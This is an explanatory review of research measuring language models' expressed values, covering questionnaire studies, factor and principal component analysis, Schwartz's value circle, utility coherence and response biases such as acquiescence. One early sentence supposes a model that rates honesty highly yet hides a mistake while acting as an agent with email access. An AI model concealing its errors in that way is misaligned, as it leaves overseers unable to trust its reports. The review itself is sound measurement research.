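# The factor structure and coherence of language models' expressed values

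## What it means to count a language model's values

A language model's expressed values are the values it states or shows in its answers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will often answer when asked whether loyalty matters more than honesty, or which of two outcomes they prefer. Researchers collect thousands of such answers and analyse them with tools that psychologists and economists developed for people. Several studies report that a few underlying dimensions account for much of the variation in the answers, and that larger models' choices fit a single ranking of outcomes better than smaller models' choices do.

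Both findings are relevant to how many degrees of freedom a trained model's values have, meaning the number of ways those values could vary independently. For example, a mixing desk with a hundred sliders has five degrees of freedom, rather than a hundred, if the sliders are joined into five groups that each move together.

### Expressed values and values that guide action

A model may rate honesty highest on a questionnaire and still hide a mistake when it works as an agent with access to a company's email. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state in answer to general prompts with their decisions in concrete scenarios. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) treat a value as latent,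 so it can only be estimated. They observe the stance of each response (support, neutral or oppose) and average the stances over 50 questions on a topic to get the model's value on it.

How well a model's abstract value preferences match its choices in dilemmas depends heavily on how one asks. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models rank 16 values in two ways, through abstract comparisons and through choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, the two rankings of one large model, Llama-3.1-405B, correlated at about 0.2, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When the abstract comparisons also allowed "equal preference" or "depends", weak preferences dropped out and the correlation rose to about 0.7. When the dilemmas offered the same options, many models declined to choose so often that the correlation fell to zero or below.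 Choices in dilemmas are closer to conduct than questionnaire answers are, but they are still written responses to written stories, so they too are expressed values.

### Three ways of eliciting values

Researchers who use questionnaires give the model a test designed for people. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 57 short descriptions of people and what matters to them, and asked each model to rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person was to itself. The method needs few resources and allows comparison with human data, but it also encourages social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of.

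Free-text methods infer a model's values from what it writes instead of asking the model about itself. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected text written by models, used one language model to extract short value-laden statements from it, and used another to score which values those statements support. The scoring model matches psychologists' judgements roughly 90% of the time, so the results partly reflect the scoring model as well as the models being studied.

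A forced choice makes the model pick one of two options. For example, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes two outcomes to the model and accepts only "A" or "B" as an answer. This produces clean data for ranking, but the model can't answer "it depends".

### Components and factors

Suppose four models rate three items from 1 to 6. The numbers are invented.

| | Caring for friends | Protecting nature | Having power over others |
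|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Model C | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Model D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The item averages are 4, 4 and 3. An item's variance is the sum of the squared distances between its responses and their average, divided by one less than the number of respondents. For the first item, that gives (4 + 0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2. The other two items also have a variance of 2, so the total variance is 6.

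Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the items that varies most across respondents. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. In this table the best weights are equal in size, with a minus sign for power: (friends + nature − power)/√3. Before the division by √3, Model A scores 6 + 6 − 1 = 11, and B, C and D each score 3. The variance of these four sums is 16, and dividing the sums by √3 divides their variance by 3, giving 5.33. The first principal component therefore explains 5.33 of the total variance of 6, or 89%. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components, and together the components explain all the variance. Here the second and third explain 5.6% each.

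Choosing how many components to keep requires judgement. According to *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data*, researchers commonly keep enough to explain 70% to 95% of the variance, but one statistician accepts this practice only for exploratory work.

Factor analysis starts from a hypothesis about where the correlations come from. It supposes that an unobserved variable, the factor, pushes several answers up or down together, and that each answer also has a part of its own:

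answer = loading × factor + item-specific part

In the table, caring and nature correlate at 0.83, and each correlates with power at −0.83. A single factor reproduces all three correlations if its loadings are 0.91 on caring and nature and −0.91 on power, because 0.91 × 0.91 is 0.83. The factor then accounts for 83% of each item's variance. The principal component reached 89% because it is a sum of the observed answers, so it also includes some of the variance specific to each item. (Four respondents would be far too few for a real factor analysis.) The literature uses "factor" and "principal component" loosely. For example, Ye and colleagues obtain their "factors" by principal component analysis.

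Variance explained depends on who is in the sample. Without Model A, the other three models all have the same score on the first component, so the combination that explained 89% of the variance now explains none, and two different components explain 50% each. With only two respondents, one component always explains 100%, because a straight line passes through any two points. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. Only two of their 50 models gave complete answers to a questionnaire about coping with stress, so the first component explained 100% of the variance, and they warn that this figure does not establish a stable structure.

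### Between models and within one model

The four rows could also be four conversations with one model, or one model playing four characters. The arithmetic would be the same, but the result would describe how one model's answers vary with the prompt and with chance, rather than how trained models differ from each other.

Variation between people and variation within a person can have the same structure. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives the example of height and weight, since taller people are typically heavier and a child gains weight while growing taller. The structures can also differ. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes data in which fear and avoidance correlated only positively between people, although some individuals were more likely to approach a situation when they felt more fear.

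For language models, the split in variance depends on what the researchers vary. *Stable Personas* (2026) assigned characters to the models, and the choice of model accounted for 0.3% of the variance in self-reported scores and 2.6% in observers' ratings. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) had a single model, GPT-5-mini, answer as many different people, several times each. On average, 82.5% of the variance was between characters and 17.5% was between repeated runs with the same character. Neither result is much evidence of how models differ without an assigned character.

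Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, come closer to that. They put ten questions from an international values survey to twelve models. For each model and question, they measured the spread of answers over ten random seeds and added the spread over 30 wordings of the prompt. This sum was larger than the spread between models in 49 of the 117 usable cases. Adding the two spreads somewhat overstates the combined noise, so 49 is a high count, but even a lower one would mean that many differences between models are hard to tell from noise. Some studies mix differences between models with differences between prompts. The 693 "subjects" of Ye and colleagues are 33 models, each under 21 prompts, so a factor drawn from such a sample may reflect the prompts as much as the models.

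### Schwartz's ten values

Most of this research borrows its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, distinguishes ten, each with its own motivating goal, and arranges them in a circle:

- self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (novelty and challenge);
- hedonism (pleasure);
- achievement (success by social standards) and power (status, and control over people and resources);
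- security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of impulses that might upset others) and tradition (respect for inherited customs);
- benevolence (the welfare of people one knows) and universalism (tolerance, and protection of all people and of nature), which borders on self-direction again.

Values next to each other on the circle are compatible, while those on opposite sides conflict. Someone who seeks personal success will tend to be comfortable pursuing power, and will sometimes have to neglect the welfare of others. Two dimensions summarise the circle. One sets achievement and power against benevolence and universalism, and the other sets self-direction and stimulation against security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz reports support for this structure from samples in 67 nations, though individuals differ widely in which values they put first.

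He still holds that people have more than two values. For example, he separates conformity from tradition, although they are adjacent on the circle, because conformity means deferring to the people one deals with and tradition means deferring to customs from the past. A later version of the theory, which Rozen and colleagues use, divides the circle into 19 values. Applying either version to language models assumes measurement invariance, meaning that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in both populations.

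### Utility functions and coherence

Forced choices lead to a different analysis, based on utility functions. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For a finite list of outcomes, one exists if the preferences are complete and transitive, which Mazeika and colleagues call coherent. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A chooser who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no utility function, because tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher number than juice, and juice a higher number than tea.

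A model may answer "A" on one run and "B" on the next, so in practice coherence is a matter of degree: how closely the choices fit one ordering. To measure it, researchers fit a statistical model to the choice probabilities. A Thurstonian model gives each outcome x a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and predicts

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

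where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means lie 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The similar Bradley-Terry model gives each outcome a score and makes the probability a logistic function of the difference between scores. A difference of 1 then yields 73%.

Coherence describes how one respondent's choices fit together, while the number of factors describes how a set of respondents differ from one another. Any list of 500 unrelated numbers gives a perfectly coherent ordering of 500 outcomes. Respondents could also all differ along a single dimension even if each had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

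### Why the count matters

A language model first learns to predict words from a very large collection of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers to produce more of the kind marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues followed small models through both stages and found that the first generally sets the values a model expresses and the second rarely changes them. The choice of data made a large difference. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations raised its probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, while fine-tuning it on synthetic instructions barely changed that probability and raised the probability of a supportive stance by 15 points.

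Training can go wrong on values, and the risk depends heavily on how many separate ways it can go wrong. Suppose a model needs n values to come out acceptably, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them do is 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.59 for n = 5 and about 0.00003 for n = 100. To keep the overall chance at 90%, each value would need a chance of about 98% if there were five values, and about 99.9% if there were a hundred.

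In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would leave the future worthless. His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition might replay one optimised experience forever. In *Complexity of value* (2016), he adds that specifying what people want would take many independent facts that no simple rule generates, and that an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes needed for the specification might achieve 0% of the value instead of 95%.

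The calculation assumes more than Yudkowsky does. It treats all n values as indispensable, whereas he holds that the loss of a single value would ruin the future only in some cases. It also assumes that errors in different values are statistically independent, which does not follow from his argument. By independent facts he means facts that cannot be derived from each other, and a model could still get many of them right or wrong together because it learned them from the same text. If a single fault in training determined whether the model got all hundred values right or all hundred wrong, the chance of success would again be 90%.

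The factor studies might help here, and there are two ways to read them. One is that few factors mean few independent values. If many models' answers to hundreds of questions vary along a handful of dimensions, then training apparently does not set each value separately. It shifts a few things, and the other values change with them. That would be unsurprising in a system that learns all its values from the same data and stores them in the same network. Developers would then have only a handful of things to get right, and could hope to check them all.

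The other reading is that factors only summarise a sample. A value on which all the sampled models agree contributes no variance and so appears in no factor, even if a different training run could easily have changed it. Models would also show few factors if their developers favoured the same few combinations of values, even if each value could be changed independently. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* criticises psychologists for using factor analyses of groups to study how an individual functions, which is legitimate only if the variation within a person matches the variation between people. Plisiecki and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to the models, questionnaires and prompts they selected. A table of answers cannot distinguish between the two readings, because values that are linked within each model and developers' shared preferences would produce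 the same pattern. Distinguishing them requires changing one value in one model and checking whether the others change too.

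## Whether questionnaire answers follow the human pattern of values

People who rate power highly also tend to rate achievement highly and benevolence lower. If a language model's answers followed the same pattern, much of their variation would lie along the two dimensions of Schwartz's circle, however many values the questionnaire listed. Whether the answers follow this pattern depends largely on how researchers get them to vary.

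### Giving a questionnaire to a model

A program sends the model the instructions from the human test, an item and the answer options. It asks for a single number or letter and records the reply as a score. It can start a new conversation for each item or keep the earlier answers in the same conversation. Rozen and colleagues put all 57 items in one prompt to test whether the answers within a session could have come from one person. When they gave the Llama models one item at a time, the results did not differ significantly.

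Choosing the respondents is harder, because two answers can only correlate if respondents differ, and a model that retakes a questionnaire often repeats itself. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at three temperatures (temperature sets how random the choice of each word is), but the answers to most items still did not vary. They therefore had the models answer as 100 fictional people, each described in a few short sentences about details such as their diet and job. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, used 150 characters of this kind and another 1,000 built from the demographic details of real survey participants. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent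 variables*, treated each model as a population and drew 401 completed questionnaires from it at random temperatures, without assigning characters.

In all these studies, each respondent is a character the model plays or a repeated run of the model, not a separately trained model, so any factors describe variation within one model.

### When the circle appears

Rozen and colleagues compared five prompts, running each 300 times per model at each of two temperatures. The basic prompt contained only the test instructions. Each of the other four also told the model to answer as a particular person, who was either someone with a given name, someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, a character the model had invented earlier, or someone who holds one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" (a prompt they call a value anchor). Their human data came from 53,472 people in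 49 cultural groups.

On average, the models mostly ranked the values as people do, with rank correlations above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt. The main exception was GPT-4 with the basic prompt, which ranked obedience to rules first of the 19 values (people ranked it 16th) and caring for close others 18th (people ranked it first).

Two groups can rank values the same way on average and still differ in which values rise and fall together. To compare the correlations between values, Rozen and colleagues placed the 19 values on a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together. They then rotated and shifted the map to match the human one as well as possible, and added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps. A sum of 0 would mean the maps were identical.

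| Prompt | Distance from the human map, lowest to highest across models and temperatures |
|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42–0.92 |
| Demographic details | 0.15–0.75 |
| Names | 0.12–0.71 |
| Invented character | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10–0.23 |

Only the value anchor brought every model close to the human circle. It did so because the models scored the anchored value highest, its neighbours on the circle slightly lower, and distant values lowest. In every model except Gemma 2 9B, the scores followed a sine-like curve around the circle.

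That curve is enough to produce the circle by itself. Suppose each value sits at an angle θ, and a session anchored at angle a gives it the score

cos(θ − a) = cos θ cos a + sin θ sin a.

All 19 scores in a session then depend on only two numbers, cos a and sin a. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation across sessions between values at θ₁ and θ₂ is cos(θ₁ − θ₂), which is 1 for values at the same angle, 0 for values a quarter-circle apart and −1 for opposites. These correlations form a perfect two-dimensional circle, but the researchers created the variation behind them by moving the anchor around the circle.

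The models did contribute something. The prompt mentioned one value, and they filled in the other 18 much as a person with that value would. So they have learned which values go together in people. This is weak evidence that their own values are linked in the same way, because with the basic prompt the sessions hardly varied and the answers to items about the same value were inconsistent. (Whether the circle also appears in a model's internal activations is a separate question.)

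Models' knowledge of how values go together also has gaps. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer as members of different demographic groups. It scored 0.51 points higher on conformity when answering as a man than as a woman, while the gap between men and women in the European Social Survey is 0.02. When they steered the model towards benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11 but its security score rose by 1.08, although the two values are not adjacent on the circle.

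### Measurement invariance and confirmatory factor analysis

The maps compare scores for whole values, each an average of three items. They take for granted that the items measure those values in a model. Psychologists test this kind of assumption with the equation of factor analysis, adding a baseline for each item:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the answer to item i, αᵢ its baseline, λᵢ its loading, ξ the factor (a trait, in this case) and εᵢ the item-specific part. Measurement invariance holds if the distribution of answers among respondents with the same ξ is the same in every group. A person and an equally open-minded language model would then have the same chance of giving each answer.

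In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) examine one questionnaire item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a human sample, the item has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounts for 0.60² = 36% of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6% of the variance. The item is therefore a poor measure of open-mindedness in that model, if the model has such a trait at all. The estimate is rough because they had to drop 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items, for which the answers never varied.

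Confirmatory factor analysis tests a whole questionnaire in this way:

1. The researchers specify in advance which items belong to which factor, and fix all other loadings at zero.
2. A program chooses the remaining loadings, and the correlations between factors, so that the covariances they imply come as close as possible to those in the data.
3. Fit indices summarise the gap that is left. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model does than one in which all items are unrelated, and by convention should be at least 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the misfit with an allowance for the model's complexity, and should be at most 0.06.
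4. If the model fits each group separately, the researchers fit the groups together. They force the loadings to be equal, then the baselines as well, then the leftover variances. If the fit clearly worsens at one of these stages, the groups differ in that respect.

Equal loadings are enough to compare how traits relate to each other, but comparing average scores also requires equal baselines. Neither Sühr and colleagues (2023) nor Peereboom and colleagues could attempt the fourth step, because the models' answers had already failed the third.

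### How the models' answers failed

Personality questionnaires usually include reversed items, so someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". Sühr and colleagues measured how much respondents agree with both. They flipped the scores of the reversed items (a 5 becomes a 1) and subtracted the average of these flipped scores from the average score on the ordinary items. A consistent respondent scores about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. Roughly a million people averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. A model that rated both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" at 3.75 out of 5 would score 1.5.

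They then gave the three models the second edition of the Big Five Inventory, which measures five broad personality traits with 60 items. In human data, the items for each trait have high loadings on one component and low loadings on the rest. None of the models showed this pattern under any prompt.

Peereboom and colleagues found similar problems with two other questionnaires. On the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality traits, GPT-3.5's answers produced impossible estimates, with correlations between factors above 1, and the software found no solution for GPT-4's answers. On the other questionnaire, which covers dark traits such as sadism and entitlement, the two models' answers had too little shared structure to justify a factor analysis. The researchers excluded a third model, GPT-4 Turbo, because its answers to several items on both questionnaires never varied.

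| Study | Questionnaire | Fit in people | Fit in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues | Big Five Inventory-2 | CFI 0.71 (on another Big Five test) | CFI 0.24–0.58 |
| Peereboom and colleagues | HEXACO-60 | CFI 0.75 | no usable solution |
| Petrov and colleagues | Big Five Inventory | IFI 0.75 | IFI 0.57–0.65, and no solution in one case |

(The IFI, or incremental fit index, means much the same as the CFI.) These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024, which are far behind current ones.

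### Why high internal consistency can mislead

Some studies of language models defend their questionnaires with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items of one scale agree. For standardised items it is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄),

where k is the number of items and r̄ their average correlation. Researchers usually accept 0.7 or more. Llama 2 reached 0.94 in the data of Sühr and colleagues, well above the human 0.87. Yet a model with a single factor per trait, which is what alpha presupposes, had a CFI of only 0.49 on the same answers.

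This can happen because the formula uses only the average of the correlations between items. Suppose a 12-item scale consists of two unrelated sets of six items, with correlations of 0.66 within each set and 0 between the sets. Of the 66 pairs of items, 30 are within a set, so the average correlation is 0.30. That gives an alpha of 0.84, which is high even though the scale measures two separate things.

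A high alpha can also hide the opposite mistake, counting one tendency as several traits. If a model's answers to all 60 items reflected only a tendency to present its character favourably, each of the five scales would be highly consistent, but all five would measure the same thing. Petrov and colleagues found signs of this in the characters from short descriptions, whose five traits correlated with each other much more strongly than they do in people. This mistake is the more serious one when counting values, and it matters for interpreting the single dimension that fifty models' questionnaire answers share.

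A good fit can also be misleading, because a factor model has little covariance to reproduce when items barely correlate. GPT-3.5 answering as the demographic characters had an RMSEA of 0.06, the same as the human sample, although most of its loadings were below 0.50. Petrov and colleagues therefore put more weight on the IFI, which is less prone to this problem and was lower for GPT-3.5 (0.57) than for people (0.75).

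### Human samples also fit poorly

The human figures in the table are also all far below 0.95. Peereboom and colleagues note that factor structures regularly differ between human samples, for example across cultures. If people's answers to questionnaires that psychologists routinely use also fail the standard test, a language model's failure may prove little.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats a CFI below 0.95 as proof that models have no traits. It is less convincing against the comparison between models and people, because the fit to human data improves when the factor model becomes more realistic. When Sühr and colleagues split each Big Five trait into its three subscales, the human CFI rose to 0.90, while the language models' CFIs stayed between 0.39 and 0.61. Adding a factor for the general tendency to agree made the human fit acceptable or close to it, but the program never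 reached a solution for the language models' answers. Peereboom and colleagues also let the data determine the factors of the HEXACO-60. The human sample gave seven factors instead of six, but they were mostly recognisable as the intended traits.

There are better reasons for caution about the failures. A hundred questionnaires is a small sample for 60 items, which can worsen the fit or prevent a solution. Peereboom and colleagues had about 400 per model, but many came from low temperatures, at which a model's answers hardly vary. More fundamentally, the five factors describe how people differ from one another. Repeated runs of one model are closer to one person answering on 400 different days, and nobody would expect the five factors to emerge from those answers.

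The failures show that a model's score on a human scale does not mean what it would for a person, but they are little evidence of how many dimensions a model's values have. Peereboom and colleagues' exploratory analysis suggested five factors for GPT-3.5 and seven for GPT-4, but these are counts of the ways random variation moved the answers.

### Newer instruments

Han and colleagues tried to build a better questionnaire from realistic material. They took 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, an online forum or an advice column, and generated five answers to each. An average of 46 people per answer rated how similar it was to their own thoughts, and also filled in a standard values questionnaire. An answer counts as an item for benevolence, for example, if people who value benevolence more rate it as closer to their own thinking. This method doesn't rely on annotators' judgments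 of what a text expresses, which can be inaccurate. When they used it to check samples from two existing datasets, only 5% and 10% of the items matched their labels.

However, their selection rule lets in many chance correlations. With 46 raters, a correlation beyond ±0.3 arises by chance about 4% of the time. Of the 5,200 correlations they tested (520 answers against ten values), 549 passed, but over 200 would have passed even if no answer reflected any value.

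They gave the items to 44 models. Most scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. Within a model family, larger models' scores differed more across the ten values, while smaller models scored similarly on all of them. The models would differ along a single dimension if every large model had the same profile as the smaller ones in its family, only more pronounced, so this pattern doesn't show that larger models have more independent values.

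In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people sort 140 moral statements, instead of rating them, into nine columns from lowest to highest priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, so nobody could rank everything highly. The analysis correlated people instead of items, so each factor is a viewpoint that several people share. Zheng and colleagues found three factors, which they called Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5).

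Twelve models ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures. Zheng and colleagues derived a three-dimensional arrangement of the statements from each model's reruns and compared it with the human arrangement, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best result was 0.37. This figure may be low simply because the human arrangement reflects disagreements between people, while the models' arrangements reflect noise between reruns. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, so they had no arrangement to compare. Ten identical rankings of 140 statements at a temperature of 0.7 look more like a mechanical ordering, such as copying the list, than firm convictions.

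In a simpler and more informative check from the same study, Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints and kept the best match. The median was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so no model's priorities closely resembled any of the three viewpoints. The rankings also depend on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers rephrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings correlated with one another at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

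The largest of these studies, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models, each question in 625 invented situations, and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people. Most of the models' answers were further from those of the nearest country than any two countries' answers were from each other. The leading closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, were on average further from the human mean than the open models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models converge on a narrow "value core".

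The evidence for narrowness is mixed. Only 11 of the 21 representative models varied less than the least varied national population. The closed models, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the most tightly packed, had a higher average spread (0.159) than the open ones (0.110). The study also compares one model's variation across situations with differences between people. It cannot show how many values the models have, because annotators assigned the questions to Schwartz's ten values in advance and Zhang and colleagues did not derive the dimensions from the answers.

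Zhang and colleagues' experiments with prompts bear more directly on whether values move together. Changing the situation shifted power, stimulation and hedonism most and left universalism and benevolence almost unchanged. They also used a prompt to raise the power score of a small Qwen model from 0.44 to 0.85, and report that the other nine values stayed close to where they had been, although elsewhere they list power in this model among the values that need retraining to change. With Rozen and colleagues' value anchors, neighbouring values moved too. The request may explain the difference, since a model asked to play a person with one strong value may also express the other values such a person would hold.

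## A single dimension shared by fifty models' questionnaire answers

Plisiecki and colleagues gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 separately trained models and treated each model as one respondent, whereas most respondents in the studies above were characters that a model played or repeated runs of one model. They looked for dimensions in the answers themselves rather than scoring the models on human traits, so they did not need measurement invariance between models and people. One component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the models' summary scores.

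### From single answers to a table of scores

The models came from 16 providers and ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.7. Each request contained one item with its answer scale, and the model replied with a single whole number. Every model answered the items under three prompts:

- a neutral prompt, which said only that the model was completing a psychometric questionnaire;
- a human-simulation prompt, which asked for the answers of a typical person;
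- an analogue prompt, which asked about whatever in the model's own processing came closest to the state described.

Plisiecki and colleagues then reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. They ran a factor analysis on the neutral answers, or a principal component analysis if the questionnaire had at least as many items as there were models with complete answers, and kept only the first factor. A model's score was the weighted sum

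S = Σ λᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is its answer to item i, standardised across models, and λᵢ is the item's loading on that factor. The result was a table with 50 rows and 45 columns. They standardised the columns, so that every questionnaire counted equally, and ran a principal component analysis on the table.

The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. The first five together explained 74.0%. In a table of random numbers of the same size, the largest component would explain about 8%, so the first component is not a product of chance.

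The models' scores on this dimension span about 19 units, or roughly four standard deviations. Command R7B, a small 2024 model from Cohere, has the highest score and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has the lowest. Closely related models from one provider can also have very different scores, which suggests that post-training is a cause. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, a follow-up by Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), gives an example from Alibaba's Qwen family. Post-training lowered one Qwen model's score for admitting to distress and flaws from 0.47 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score of a similarly sized model from the previous generation.

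### What the component measures

Plisiecki and colleagues call the component the Pinocchio dimension, after the puppet who wants to be a real boy. In their interpretation, models at the high end describe themselves as having feelings, sensations and an inner voice, and models at the low end do not.

To test this, they correlated the answers to each item with the models' scores on the component, then predicted these correlations from the meaning of the item's words. Words such as "dizziness", "trembling" and "despair" went with higher correlations. Words about sponsorship and restaurants went with lower ones, a pattern with no obvious psychological meaning. The meaning of the words explained only about 7% of the differences in correlation between items.

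If models disagree because some claim feelings and others don't, they should disagree less under the human-simulation prompt, which asks them all to answer as a typical person. The variance of a typical item fell by 61% under this prompt and rose by 20% under the analogue prompt. However, asking for an average person makes answers more uniform whatever the item is about. The items whose variance fell by the largest proportion include some on mental imagery and inner speech, but also "Is persistent, works until the task is finished".

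In the most informative test, three psychology students who did not see the models' answers rated items from 1 to 7 on six qualities. For 289 of these items, Plisiecki and colleagues used the six ratings together to predict how strongly each item correlated with the component.

| Rated quality of the item | Standardised coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inner-life content | 0.233 | 0.054 to 0.413 |
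| Observable behaviour | −0.093 | −0.257 to 0.072 |
| Beliefs and judgements about the world | 0.036 | −0.126 to 0.199 |
| Dependence on human circumstances | −0.011 | −0.127 to 0.106 |
| Pleasantness | 0.033 | −0.119 to 0.184 |
| Social desirability | −0.406 | −0.653 to −0.159 |

The six ratings jointly explained 22.1% of the variance between items. Inner-life content matters, as the Pinocchio interpretation predicts, but social desirability is the stronger predictor. High-scoring models tend to agree with items that make the respondent look bad, so "admits to flaws" describes the dimension at least as well as "claims to have experiences".

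These coefficients are rough because the questionnaires do not all number their scales in the same direction. "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" correlates with the component at 0.82, while "I often feel lonely because I have few close friends" correlates at −0.63. On the loneliness item's questionnaire, 1 means "strongly agree", so the negative sign means that models at the high end agree with both statements. Correcting the numbering doesn't change the models' positions, but the analyses of words and ratings used the uncorrected signs. Seven of the ten most negative correlations belong to one questionnaire about impulses and reactions to reward, on whose standard scale 1 also means agreement ("very true for me"). Plisiecki and colleagues first described the low end of the dimension as "behavioural reactivity", largely because of that questionnaire, but the description was probably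 an artefact of the numbering.

### Dimensions lost before the count

Keeping only the first factor from each questionnaire can understate how many ways the models differ. Suppose each of the 45 questionnaires measured a different value, but all of them also picked up the models' tendency to claim feelings. If that tendency were slightly stronger than the value in every questionnaire, each first factor would capture the tendency, and the factors for the values would be discarded. The final table would show one dimension, although the models also differed on 45 values.

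Keeping a single dimension discarded much of the variance in answers to the real questionnaires. Answers to the Schwartz values questionnaire had three factors, and the one that Plisiecki and colleagues kept accounted for 20% of the variance. For the second edition of the Big Five Inventory, they kept one of eleven components, and it explained 30%.

In the follow-up, Plisiecki and colleagues skipped this step and analysed 1,308 items directly. The first four components explained 19.2%, 8.4%, 5.1% and 3.5% of the variance. Much of the drop from 47.1% to 19.2% is due to noise. When the same models answered the same item twice, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.53, so nearly half of the variance in single answers is noise that no component could explain. The first component explains about 36% of the remaining variance, which is still a large share for one dimension.

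They also split the models into random halves and compared the components from each half, on a scale where 1 means identical loadings. The average match was 0.77 for the first component, 0.48 for the second and 0.21 for the third, so they kept two. But each half had only 25 models, so a smaller dimension could be real and still fail this test, and two is better read as the minimum number of dimensions.

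The 50 models are also less varied than their number suggests. They include seven from OpenAI, six from Anthropic and six from Google, and models from one company often share data and training methods. When Plisiecki and colleagues left out one provider at a time, both components stayed nearly the same (every match was at least 0.93), so no single company's models account for them. This check cannot remove the influence of what all providers share, such as similar training text and a similar idea of how an assistant should talk. Plisiecki and colleagues predict that models trained towards a different ideal might differ along other dimensions.

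### Agreeing whatever the item says

A model that tends to agree with everything will score high on every questionnaire in which agreement counts towards the trait. If models differ in this tendency, called acquiescence, their scores on unrelated questionnaires will be correlated and produce a large first component.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the variation between models comes from such habits. They used questionnaires with many reversed items. On a scale with midpoint m, a respondent with trait level θ and response bias b has these expected averages:

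ordinary items: θ + b

reversed items: 2m − θ + b

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. The correlation ρ between the averages across respondents therefore shows whether the trait or the bias varies more, and bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance. Among nearly 21,000 people, ρ ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 for the Big Five traits, so bias accounted for 9–16% of the variance. Among 56 language models, ρ ranged from 0.61 to 0.81, so bias accounted for 81–90%.

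These figures probably overstate the problem for the 50 models in the Pinocchio study. The models in Meyer and colleagues' sample were mostly open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and five of the 56 gave the same number to every personality item. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but still more biased than people.

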